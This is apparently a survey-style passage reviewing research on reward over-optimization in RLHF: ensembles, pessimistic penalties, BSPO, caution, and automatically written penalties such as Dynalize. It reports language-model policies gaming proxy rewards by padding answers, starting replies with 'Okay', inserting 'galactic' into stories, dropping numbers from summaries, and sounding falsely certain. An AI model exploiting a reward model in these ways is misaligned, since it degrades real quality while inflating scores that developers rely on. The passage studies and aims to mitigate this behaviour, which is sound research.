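Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how much worse a proxy reward model gets on unfamiliar outputs. They call an answer *unsupported* if it contains a token (a word or part of a word) that, based on the reward model's training data, would almost never appear at that point. They paired answers that policies produced during training with the starting model's answers to the same prompts, then checked whether the proxy picked the same winner as the gold model. The proxy and gold model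 agreed for 75.9% of the supported answers and 58.1% of the unsupported ones. Guessing would give about 50%.

Unfamiliarity is therefore evidence that the proxy's score may be wrong. It is weaker evidence about the answer's quality, because the proxy can underrate good answers as well as overrate bad ones.

Dai and colleagues also object that ensembles and similar penalties change the scores of familiar outputs. The reward models in an ensemble seldom give exactly the same score, so the penalty lowers the scores of even those answers that the models score accurately. Their own method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), gives a very low value to unsupported tokens and leaves the value of supported ones unchanged. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, BSPO's gold score kept rising, while policies trained with ensembles of four reward models still overoptimized, perhaps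 because all four models overrated the same unfamiliar answers. Eisenstein and colleagues had already identified this failure.

Under idealized conditions, BSPO provably finds the best policy among those that use only supported tokens. This set excludes any genuine improvement that needs an unsupported token. BSPO avoids penalizing familiar answers, but it does not distinguish improvements from hacks among unfamiliar ones.

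### How large the penalty should be

Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable settings of λ, the weight on disagreement, worked about equally well, but Sun and colleagues found a setting that was clearly too high. Their reward model gives each answer a bell curve of possible rewards instead of a single number. They define an answer's uncertainty as the average overlap between its curve and those of other answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract λ times this overlap from the mean reward. They used GPT-4o-mini instead of a held-out reward model to judge whether the trained policy's answers were better than GPT-4o's.

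With λ at 0, the policy did about as well as one trained on an ordinary reward model, improving at first and then getting worse. With λ at 10, it improved for longer and reached a higher win rate. With λ at 50, it failed to learn a stable way of answering. At that weight, differences in overlap can change the reward by up to 50 points, which can easily outweigh the differences in quality that the policy is supposed to learn from.

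This is underoptimization extreme enough to be visible. A weight of 20 might have suppressed some good answers while still producing a smooth, rising curve. The three weights that Sun and colleagues tried show that a deduction can be too large, but not at what weight good answers start to be lost.

Their measure of uncertainty also complicates the result, because overlap depends on an answer's mean reward as well as the width of its curve. Suppose all the other answers have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ at 10, an answer with the same curve overlaps with them completely and loses 10 points. An answer with a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of only 0.32 and loses 3.2 points, so the deduction increases its lead over the first from 3 points to almost 10. Some of the benefit at λ = 10 may therefore come from favouring answers that stand out, which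 an ordinary pessimistic reward doesn't do.

### A benchmark where most precautions did worse than none

Wang and colleagues used several methods to train a 500-million-parameter policy on the same prompts. The main proxy had about 184 million parameters and agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. One baseline was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. None of the runs used a KL penalty. Wang and colleagues measured the gold reward every five updates and reported each method's highest gain over the starting policy.

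| Method | Peak gain in gold reward | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 1.00 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 42 |
| Value-robust | 0.79 | 33 |
| Regret-robust, simple version | 1.17 | 29 |
| Regret-robust, full version | 1.43 | 32 |

Plain PPO did better than BSPO, the value-robust method and both ensembles. This suggests that pessimism holds back real gains, but the comparison with the ensembles doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism. Their five members were small reward models of different designs, and none was the proxy that PPO used, so the ensembles may have done worse simply because their reward models were weaker. The uncertainty-weighted ensemble scored 1.00, while the same ensemble scored 0.94 with averaging, so the deduction for disagreement helped slightly.

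The value-robust method provides better evidence of excessive pessimism, since it used the same proxy as PPO. It spreads the policy's probability over several answers, whether or not the top one is doubtful, which is different from taking the lowest score in an ensemble. At its peak, the policy was about as far from the starting point as the full regret-robust policy, but had gained only a little more than half as much. The method had let the policy move away from its start but stopped it from committing to the answers that scored best.

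The simple version of the regret-robust method gives one sampled answer per prompt the whole bonus for being high-scoring but rare. The full version divides the bonus among the sampled answers and increases it as the policy moves away from its starting point. The simple version did worse than GRPO, the method it modifies, so guarding against regret instead of low value wasn't enough to produce the best result.

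Tuning may also have contributed to the full version's lead. Wang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of its two main settings and used the gold model to help choose among them. They describe no similar search for the uncertainty-weighted ensemble, which they ran with λ at 1. A developer without a gold model would have to choose the settings another way and might get less than 1.43.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other proxies. With one that agreed with the gold model on only 73.6% of pairs, overoptimization was more severe and the methods' gold scores were further apart. With the other, which agreed on 95.2% of pairs, all the methods finished closer together, including the value-robust one. A precaution has few errors to prevent when the proxy is nearly right, and in these runs it also seems to have sacrificed less gold score. The regret-robust method's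 lead over the value-robust one narrowed as the proxy became more accurate. This fits a little poorly with the theorem that favours the regret-robust method when the proxy ranks every answer correctly, so something else must explain most of the gap in the main benchmark.

### Peak scores and final scores

Coste and colleagues found that conservative ensembles did better than a single reward model, while Wang and colleagues found the reverse, partly because they compared different points in training. Coste and colleagues compared scores after a fixed amount of optimization (12,500 samples for best-of-n and usually 3,000 steps for PPO). Wang and colleagues compared the highest score each method reached at any time.

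A conservative reward can look worse than an ordinary one when their peak scores are compared, and better when their final scores are. In Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, the gain at distance d is d(α − βd). Suppose an ordinary proxy has α = 1 and β = 0.1, and a conservative one has α = 0.8 and β = 0.07, so that it improves more slowly and declines more slowly. The ordinary proxy's gain peaks at 2.5 and the conservative one's at about 2.3, which is 9% lower. But if both continue to d = 9, the ordinary proxy's gain falls to 0.9 and the conservative one's only to 1.5, which is 70% higher.

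Sun and colleagues reported both the height of each method's peak and when it came:

| Reward used in training | Step with the highest win rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble, worst-case | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 896 | 47.8% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles let the policy train for 40% longer before it got worse, but their best results were hardly different from the single model's. An ensemble would have helped a developer who planned to train for 900 steps, but one who could recognise the best point and stop there would have gained almost nothing, despite having to train five reward models.

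Without a gold model, it is difficult to recognise the best point to stop training. Dai and colleagues tested a method that holds the proxy score near a chosen limit. The proxy score stayed there, but the gold score kept changing, so even a well-chosen limit on the proxy didn't hold the policy's quality steady. Developers can ask people to rate samples during training, but such ratings are expensive and noisy, and those who rely on them will often stop too early or too late.

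Comparing peak scores makes an ordinary proxy look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes that training stops at the best moment. Comparing final scores can make it look worse, because training may continue long after a careful developer would have stopped. A conservative reward helps most when the developer has little idea when to stop. Coste and colleagues concluded that early stopping was no longer necessary with ensembles, whose gold scores stayed close to their best when PPO was extended to 10,000 steps with noisy labels and a small KL penalty.

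The two studies also differ in their training labels and baselines. Coste and colleagues got their largest gains with a quarter of the labels reversed, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their main proxy on clean labels from the gold model. Noisy labels cause each reward model to make more mistakes that the others don't share, which an ensemble can average out or detect. Coste and colleagues also compared their ensembles with single models of the same kind, while Wang and colleagues compared theirs with a different and probably stronger model. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from comparing peaks with final scores.

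In nearly all these studies, the researchers' own method ranked first. BSPO had the highest gold scores in Dai and colleagues' experiments but did worse than plain PPO in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Researchers usually know their own method best and tune it most carefully, so a method's rank in the paper that introduces it is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

### Errors that a gold model can miss

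The gold model is also a reward model, and it can also score unfamiliar answers wrongly. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the main proxy and the gold model both used the DeBERTa architecture, and the proxy was trained on the gold model's labels. If both overrate a certain kind of answer, a hack that exploits this looks like an improvement, and a deduction that blocks the hack appears to reduce quality.

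The opposite error, underrating a good output, makes pessimism look better than it is. For example, a policy may produce a correct but unusual explanation that the gold model underrates because its training data included nothing similar. A conservative reward that blocks the explanation loses a genuine improvement, but the gold score doesn't fall and may rise. Both errors are most likely on unfamiliar outputs, which are the ones in dispute, and gold scores don't show which error is more common.

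Some of Coste and colleagues' sample answers illustrate the problem. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy that PPO had trained on a single reward model repeatedly described Seattle–Tacoma as a major hub. The policy trained on the uncertainty-weighted reward gave a more varied answer, but put the airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south, so the repetitive answer's figure of 10 miles from the centre was much closer. Coste and colleagues call the conservative methods' samples strong, and they are easier to read. A reward model might well score them higher without penalizing the wrong distance.

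Dai and colleagues add that a gold model is more consistent than people. A proxy is easier to train on labels from one consistent judge than on labels from many annotators with different tastes. Coste and colleagues reversed some labels at random, but this only partly makes up for the difference, because people don't disagree at random. They may disagree most about unusual answers, and an ensemble trained on their labels would then be less certain about novel answers than the one in the experiment.

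Even a perfect gold model wouldn't show which outputs a deduction had removed, because the researchers report averages over all prompts.

Best-of-n sampling makes it simple to count the good outputs lost, because the mean and the uncertainty-weighted rule can choose from the same answers. Researchers could take the prompts on which the two rules choose differently and check which choice has the higher gold score. Coste and colleagues' win rates compare each rule with a single reward model, not with the other rule. Suppose the deduction changed the choice on 500 of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model scored the new choice higher on 300 of them. The average gold score would probably rise, but the deduction would have replaced a better answer with a worse one on up to 200 prompts.

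## Experiments judged by correct answers

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, researchers don't need a gold model. A program compares the final number with an answer key, and an unusual solution earns the same credit as a familiar one if the number is right. Length and a confident tone don't affect the result, so a hack that fools the reward model doesn't also raise the measured true reward. However, the comparison doesn't test whether the reasoning is sound, and the program first has to find the final answer in the text.

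### A penalty for unpredictable answers

Yu and colleagues call their method *caution*. It reduces a learning system's reward for situations the system predicts badly. This reverses a technique called curiosity, which gives a bonus for those situations because bad predictions are a sign of novelty.

When a reward model reads an answer, its layers turn the text into lists of numbers, called features. Yu and colleagues took the features from the tenth layer and trained a second network, the predictor, to reproduce them. The training examples were up to 5,000 typical answers that the language model had written to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Nobody had to mark these answers right or wrong. The predictor becomes accurate on answers like those and less accurate on others, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

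cautious reward = reward − λ × (distance between predicted and actual features)²

Yu and colleagues illustrate the aim with a problem about how many pages someone writes in a year. The reward model ranks a chatty wrong answer of 100 first and a terse correct answer of 624 last. After the deduction, the correct answer ranks above the wrong one.

A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each problem. The researchers tested the same predictor, without retraining, on the harder math problems in MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics.

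| Answer chosen by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, at 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, at 512 | BigBench-Hard, peak | BigBench-Hard, at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy at 512 samples by 9.6 points and peak accuracy by 3.3 points. The higher peak means that even a developer who knew the best number of samples would have gained from caution, whereas the ensembles in Sun and colleagues' experiments mostly delayed the decline. The paper's largest claimed improvement, 15.5%, is less informative because it compares caution's peak with the ordinary method's accuracy at 512 samples. Comparing both at 512 gives 13.4%.

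On the other two sets, the penalty alone did better than the penalty combined with the reward. Yu and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations, which they say dominate a reward model's scores on problems much harder than those it was trained on. On that account, BigBench-Hard tests what to do with a reward model that has failed, and ignoring its scores worked best there.

They also varied the strength of the penalty on GSM8K. In this test, λ is a mixing weight, where 0 uses only the reward and 1 uses only the penalty. For comparison, they trained a predictor on the features of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's.

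| λ | Peak, caution | Peak, random features | At 512, caution | At 512, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 78.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 78.7% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 78.5% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 78.1% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1.0 | 81.3% | 77.0% | 79.8% | 72.9% |

With random features, each increase in λ lowered the peak, while accuracy at 512 rose until λ reached 0.8. A penalty that stops some hacks but also discards good answers would produce this pattern. With the reward model's own features, the peak and accuracy at 512 both rose until λ reached 0.8, so the penalty's effect depends on how one measures unfamiliarity.

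In the last row, where λ = 1, the method picks the most predictable answer regardless of quality. Its peak is still only 0.8 points below the best setting's, so predictability alone is nearly enough to pick out correct answers on GSM8K.

A better predictor didn't help either. The most elaborate predictors reproduced the features with about half the error of the simple ones, but their peak accuracy was about 80%, compared with about 82% for the simple ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the elaborate predictors having also become good at predicting unfamiliar answers. The size of the deduction therefore depends on how limited the predictor is, and a developer has no obvious way to choose that in advance.

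### Correct answers or correctly formatted ones?

The GSM8K prompt told the language model to end its answer with four hash marks followed by the number. In one of the paper's examples, a long, wrong answer to a problem about laundry lacks that ending. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct answer to another problem has the ending, and the penalty moved it from 976th to first.

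An appendix plots the reward and penalty of every answer to two more GSM8K problems, marking which answers are correct, and prints two answers to each. One problem asks what someone owes on a $100 loan after three months at 2% a month. The answer with the higher reward treats the rate as annual and arrives at $105, while the one with the lower penalty gets the correct $106. Again, the wrong answer lacks the required final line and the right one has it. The same is true of the other problem, and of all six answers printed in these case studies, so they can't show whether the penalty detects bad reasoning or a missing line.

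Yu and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. They note that on easier problems most answers contain the correct number but not all follow the format, and that selecting by the penalty alone at least filters out the badly formatted ones. The scores on the harder sets also support this explanation. Many BigBench-Hard tasks offer a short list of options, so blind guessing would get far more than 1.7% right. A score that low suggests that most of the chosen answers had no final answer that the program could recognise. Format failures and answers that reached the limit of 1,024 tokens before finishing may also explain some of the low scores on MATH-500.

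Following the requested format is part of what the designer wants, so a penalty that encourages it is useful. But a developer could get the same benefit, without penalizing any other kind of novelty, by discarding every answer that lacks the four hash marks and choosing the one with the highest reward from the rest. Yu and colleagues did not include this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 9.6-point gain came from formatting.

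### When the good answers are the familiar ones

GSM8K would be a weak test of whether caution blocks genuine improvement even if formatting explained none of the gain. Its correct answers are mostly typical ones, so a method that prefers typical answers will usually pick a correct one. Every correct answer also gets the same credit, so losing an ingenious solution doesn't lower the score as long as an ordinary correct solution is still among the 512. The penalty reduces measured accuracy only on problems where the correct answers are unfamiliar and the familiar ones are wrong.

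MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard should contain more problems like that, since the language model usually fails on both benchmarks. The penalty still raised accuracy on them, which counts in its favour. But if the scores are low because of formatting, many of the failures may have been ordinary solutions with a missing or misplaced final line.

Yu and colleagues' proof assumes that unfamiliar features never make an answer better, so it doesn't address the difficult case. It represents each answer as a list of familiar and unfamiliar features. The true reward depends only on the familiar ones. The proxy weighs those correctly but also gives arbitrary weight to the unfamiliar ones, which are pure noise in this model. Penalizing the unfamiliar features therefore removes noise without penalizing anything that makes an answer good.

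Within the model, ordinary best-of-n achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible true reward:

1 / √(1 + ρ²)

Here ρ is the spread in the proxy that comes from unfamiliar features, divided by the spread that comes from familiar ones. If the two are equal, best-of-n gets 71% of the reward a perfect scorer would get from the same answers. With a suitable penalty, caution falls short of the best possible reward by no more than a fixed amount as n grows. The best possible reward keeps rising slowly, so the fraction caution achieves approaches 100%. However, the model doesn't reproduce the problem that motivated the method, which is that best-of-n got worse with more samples in the experiments. In the model, best-of-n gets a fixed fraction of the best possible reward, so its reward also keeps rising with n.

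### Is the rival method too conservative?

Yu and colleagues aim their criticism of crude restraints at InferenceTimePessimism, Huang and colleagues' method with the χ² penalty. They say it is too conservative even towards better answers that are only slightly unfamiliar. Adam Block is an author of both papers, so he is partly criticizing his own work.

The evidence for the criticism is limited. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues found that caution resisted reward hacking better than the rival method, and that combining the two was about as stable as caution alone. They measured overall accuracy, without identifying any slightly unfamiliar answers that the rival had blocked. The methods are also more alike than the criticism suggests. Caution's predictor learns from the language model's own answers, so both methods tend to penalize answers the model rarely writes. Caution can spare a rare answer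 if the reward model's features for it are still easy to predict, but it can't check whether the answer is good.

Huang and colleagues' own experiments are more revealing. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem and drew repeated samples from them. They then compared best-of-n at 8,192 samples with InferenceTimePessimism, using three sets of questions, four language models and four reward models. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH and the college mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Counting which method had the higher average accuracy in each of the 44 comparisons gives:

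| Reward model, smallest to largest | Pessimism ahead | Best-of-n ahead | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| GEMMA-RM | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| LLAMA-RM | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| ARMO-RM | 4 | 7 | 0 |

Many of the differences are smaller than their margins of error, but the results clearly differ by reward model size. Pessimism did better in 20 of 22 comparisons with the two smaller reward models and in 8 of 22 with the two larger ones.

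The clearest contrast comes from the language model Mistral-7B on GSM8K. With OASST as the reward model, best-of-n was 12% less accurate than a single answer, while pessimism was 4% more accurate. With ARMO-RM, best-of-n raised accuracy by 64% and pessimism by only 53%, so pessimism must have lost at least 6% of the correct answers that best-of-n found. It lost them even though the comparison favoured it, since Huang and colleagues reported the best penalty strength they tried but did not tune the number of samples for best-of-n.

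That 6% is a rare direct measurement of good answers lost to conservatism, but the lost answers weren't necessarily unfamiliar. InferenceTimePessimism picks at random among the answers that score above a threshold, so it sometimes returns a wrong answer when a right one scored higher. A weaker penalty would have behaved more like best-of-n and probably lost fewer right answers.

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for their mixed results. When every answer is simply right or wrong, their coverage theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n will do about as well as any method can, so pessimism can improve results only a little. They suggest that grading whole proofs instead of final answers might reveal larger differences between the methods. They also plotted ARMO-RM's scores for answers to one GSM8K problem and found that no wrong answer scored as high as the best right answer, so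 with enough samples best-of-n would always choose a right answer. They concede that their method may be overly conservative when a reward model already underrates good answers by a large margin.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) sets the amount of pessimism separately for each prompt, based on how the scores are distributed near the top. It rescales scores to run from 0 to 1, models the share of answers within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ), and estimates κ for each prompt. If κ is 0.5, about 1% of answers score within 0.1 of the maximum. If κ is 2, about 32% do. The paper's theory favours less pessimism when κ is small, because a cautious rule would seldom pick the rare high-scoring answers. It favours more when κ is large, because best-of-n then selects answers with extreme scores, where the reward model's errors are worst.

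Hsu and colleagues report that the adaptive rule beat fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human-preference tests. But the rule uses only the proxy's scores, so it treats excellent answers and hacks the same when they produce the same pattern of scores.

### Conservative training before reinforcement learning

Developers can also be cautious earlier, by keeping a language model close to its starting point during preference training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that such a model exploits a reward model more when reinforcement learning follows, although developers might expect it to do so less.

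They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO, using different values of β, the strength of the pull towards the starting model. Each copy then went through reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, with the average score of three small reward models as its reward. The experiment tests the effect of a conservative starting point, because the reward itself was not pessimistic.

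At each check, the researchers divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. They called the difference the Goodhart gap and measured damage by adding up the positive gaps over the run. The damage was 31.1 for the lowest β, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest.

Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so their ordering can't support the statistical significance the paper claims. The reinforcement learning also differed between the runs, because its own KL penalty increased with β, so any difference in damage could have come from either stage.

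The damage measure has a more serious problem. The gap was negative for most of the training, which means that accuracy had grown more than the proxy, each relative to its starting value. Sahoo and colleagues interpret a negative gap as the proxy overestimating true performance, which is the reverse. For the lowest β, the gap fell as far as −3 million. Their formula adds about 0.00000012 to each starting value to avoid dividing by zero. If the first check found no correct answers and a later one found 36% correct, the gap would be about −3 million. The most extreme number in the experiment may therefore be an ordinary improvement divided by a tiny number, and the damage measure would count it as zero.

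Sahoo and colleagues explain their result by saying that conservative training narrows the range of answers, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer ways to improve other than exploiting the reward model. They measure this range by *entropy*, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options. But the three copies had almost the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82. The paper's mathematics also conflicts with the explanation. Its proposition is that entropy falls or stays the same as β increases, but the derivative in the proof is positive or zero, which means entropy rises or stays the same.

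The most conservative copy's answers were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the least conservative copy's, yet the reward models disagreed more about them. If that holds up in a larger experiment, staying near familiar outputs would not guarantee reliable scores. This experiment doesn't establish that conservative preference training causes reward hacking.

### Sorting unfamiliar answers into right and wrong

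No published study seems to have labelled unfamiliar outputs as good or bad and then reported how a penalty treated each group. Yu and colleagues come closest by plotting correct and incorrect answers, but only for two problems. They also discuss wrong answers that the reward model overrated and well-formatted answers that it underrated, but they don't count the correct answers that the penalty pushed down.

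An answer key would make it simple to count the correct answers that a conservative reward penalizes. Huang and colleagues already had thousands of answers to each problem and knew which were correct. Researchers could rank such answers by the size of the deduction and compare the share of correct answers among the most and least penalized. They would need to do this separately for problems where the most common answer is wrong, because a good but unfamiliar answer is worth keeping there. They would also need to accept a correct number in any format. Otherwise, they could not separate the effect of unusual reasoning from that of missing hash marks.

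## Inspection of outputs, and penalties aimed at named faults

An average score can show that training has made a language model worse, but not which of its behaviors changed. To find that out, someone has to read the answers or measure a feature such as length. Once the developer has identified a specific fault, they can penalize it without penalizing other unfamiliar answers.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

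Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured average scores and then examined the trained models' outputs. Their reward models learned from human annotations, whereas Coste and colleagues' had learned from a gold model's labels. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing articles without adding false claims.

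The 25 models hardly differed in accuracy on data like their training data. The largest ones picked the preferred Reddit summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they made different choices more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often, which fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion that the members of an ensemble built on one pretrained model are too alike.

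Ensembles of five reward models helped. With the largest reward models, the Reddit summary chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time, according to an even larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five models from the same pretraining seed raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five from different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%.

The rule for combining the scores mattered less. The mean usually performed best or close to it. The more conservative rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries, and the minimum was worse overall. Hahami and colleagues explain that the minimum discards all but the lowest score, which is a poor guide when the ensemble is small or its members are alike. Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from averaging different models rather than from pessimism.

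Taking the minimum also works poorly when the reward models have different zero points. Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between rewards for the same prompt, so each model's zero point is arbitrary. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 points below the others', the minimum will nearly always be that model's score, and the ensemble will act like a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

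Reinforcement learning with ensembles that had different pretraining seeds seldom led to overoptimization, as measured by the larger reward model. But that model was trained on the same data as the ensembles. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, showed more reward hacking.

### Faults that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the trained policies' outputs with the preference data and the starting policies. They found five habits that had grown, both in policies trained on the ensemble's mean and in those trained on its individual members.

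About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data used a certain list format, which was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. After training, about half of the policy's answers used it. Reddit summaries doubled in length and in overlap with the original post, although annotators had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from many of them. Omitting numbers leaves fewer claims to get wrong but makes a summary less informative.

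The missing numbers are clearly a loss, but the lists are harder to judge. Eisenstein and colleagues chose these habits because they were far from the preference data and the starting policy, and a genuine improvement could also be far from both. Some of the lists may have suited the question. The list format also reached 50% with only three of the five reward models, so a stricter rule than the mean might have curbed it. Length and missing numbers are stronger examples of a shared error, because all five reward models pushed the policy in the same direction.

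Suppose five reward models learn from answers of about 100 words, and each comes to score longer answers slightly higher, by 0.009, 0.0095, 0.010, 0.0105 and 0.011 points per word. Their scores run from 0.9 to 1.1 at 100 words and from 9 to 11 at 1,000 words. Padding therefore still raises the reward if the reward is the lowest of the five scores, which goes from 0.9 to 9. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 takes only 0.25 points off the longer answer's mean of 10, and adding words would keep raising the penalized reward until the answer reached 20,000 words.

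Disagreement within an ensemble is a good signal of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers, where small differences between the models change whether an answer is rated good or bad. But far from the training data, the models can all extrapolate the same trend too far and still nearly agree.

A penalty for disagreement can therefore leave the padding unpenalized and lower the scores of good answers that the models rate differently, as in the earlier example with three scorers.

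Disagreement among annotators might reveal some faults that an ensemble misses. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowered rewards when either the learned models or the annotators disagreed. In a small grid world with a trap that paid a misleading reward, an ordinary agent entered the trap about 16 times in the final evaluation. Discounting for the models' disagreement alone reduced this to 4, and adding the annotators' disagreement reduced it to about zero. But the annotators were simulated, and Singha had programmed one of them to give erratic rewards at the trap, so the disagreement there was built in. The discounting also delayed a real gain, because the agent took until about episode 400 to settle on the true goal.

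### Penalties written during training

A developer who notices that a reward model overrates lists can subtract points for unnecessary lists. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) automate this during policy training. They tested their method, Dynalize, on replies to counselling patients and on short stories.

Every five training steps, a large language model called GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent answers, two to each of 16 prompts, along with their rewards and a record of which ones scored above the average for their prompt. It looks for flaws in those high-scoring answers, since training already discourages the others, and it must cite examples. The method discards a proposed penalty if it overlaps with an existing one or if the flaw appears in answers to fewer than two prompts. A smaller language model, the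 judge, then compares every new answer with the current list of penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 points. The method retires a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

GLM 5.2 writes the penalties. Its instructions are to list flaws that clearly make an answer worse, and to describe them so narrowly that a normal, good reply won't match. The prompt includes the line "an empty list is always better than placing a penalty on genuine quality." The judge only decides whether a description fits, so good answers will lose points if a description is too broad.

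The new information in this method is GLM 5.2's opinion about what counts as a flaw. The method needs information of this kind because scores alone don't show which features cause quality. Miller and colleagues proved this for classifiers.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Average late in training | Reward-model score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
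| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

The counselling benchmark is scored from 1 to 6 and the story benchmark from 0 to 100. The penalties raised the peak as well as the late average.

GLM 5.2 also graded both benchmarks, so it could have given higher scores to answers without the faults it had named. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models grade the same counselling conversations. Late in training, both gave the penalized policy a lead at least as large as GLM 5.2 had. The counselling result still rests on one training run of each kind, and no psychologist rated the conversations.

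Reading the outputs shows what the reward model had been encouraging. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to include "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, "Okay" spread just as fast until a penalty covered it. The method can't prevent a new hack, because the hack has to appear in several answers before the method can penalize it.

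Much of the improvement was in style. Late in training, the penalized policy scored 0.37 points higher for natural, unformulaic communication than the best version trained on the reward model alone. That is almost half of its total gain across the five criteria. It gained only 0.07 for clinical accuracy and 0.03 for the therapeutic relationship.

### Good replies that match a penalty

Baldo and colleagues counted how often each penalty applied, but the counts don't show how many of the penalized replies were good. Some of the penalties seem to risk punishing good replies. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern explanations, such as why an exercise works or how sleep affects mood. If all five were active at once, a reply with one such explanation could lose 2.5 points, while the average reward-model score late in training was about 1. Most of the five descriptions specify an excessive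 or unrequested explanation, but a patient can benefit from an explanation without asking for it.

Baldo and colleagues point out that beginning one reply with "Okay" is harmless and that the fault lies in beginning most replies that way. But the judge is given only one reply and its conversation, so it can't detect how common the opening has become. To suppress the habit, the method has to penalize replies that are individually fine.

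One printed pair of replies shows that penalties might also remove practical help. The patient had given in to irritation and had a family brunch that morning. The policy trained without penalties gave a long, formulaic reply, but it offered three things to try at the brunch, such as pausing for three seconds before reacting. The penalized policy asked only what the irritation had looked like. A counsellor might well prefer the shorter reply, but it gave the patient nothing to try at the brunch.

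In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured false penalties of this kind in five existing reward models. For each of many school mathematics problems, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer averaging 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. A reward model that judges correctness should rank both correct versions above the wrong answer equally often. An older model favoured the padded version. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length that could be gamed, and this created the opposite bias. These models were more likely to rank a correct answer below a wrong one if the correct answer was padded.

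Hedging had a similar effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on these reward models would learn to sound certain even when it had good reason to be unsure.

Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates padded answers from concise ones, and removed it. This reduced both kinds of length bias without making the models less accurate on the ordinary answers. The technique also worked for hedging, but not for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, which doesn't correspond to one simple direction.

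Removing a preference entirely can also be a mistake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares reward models' preferences with people's.

| Feature | Reward models favour it, before correction | After correction | People favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 20.9% |

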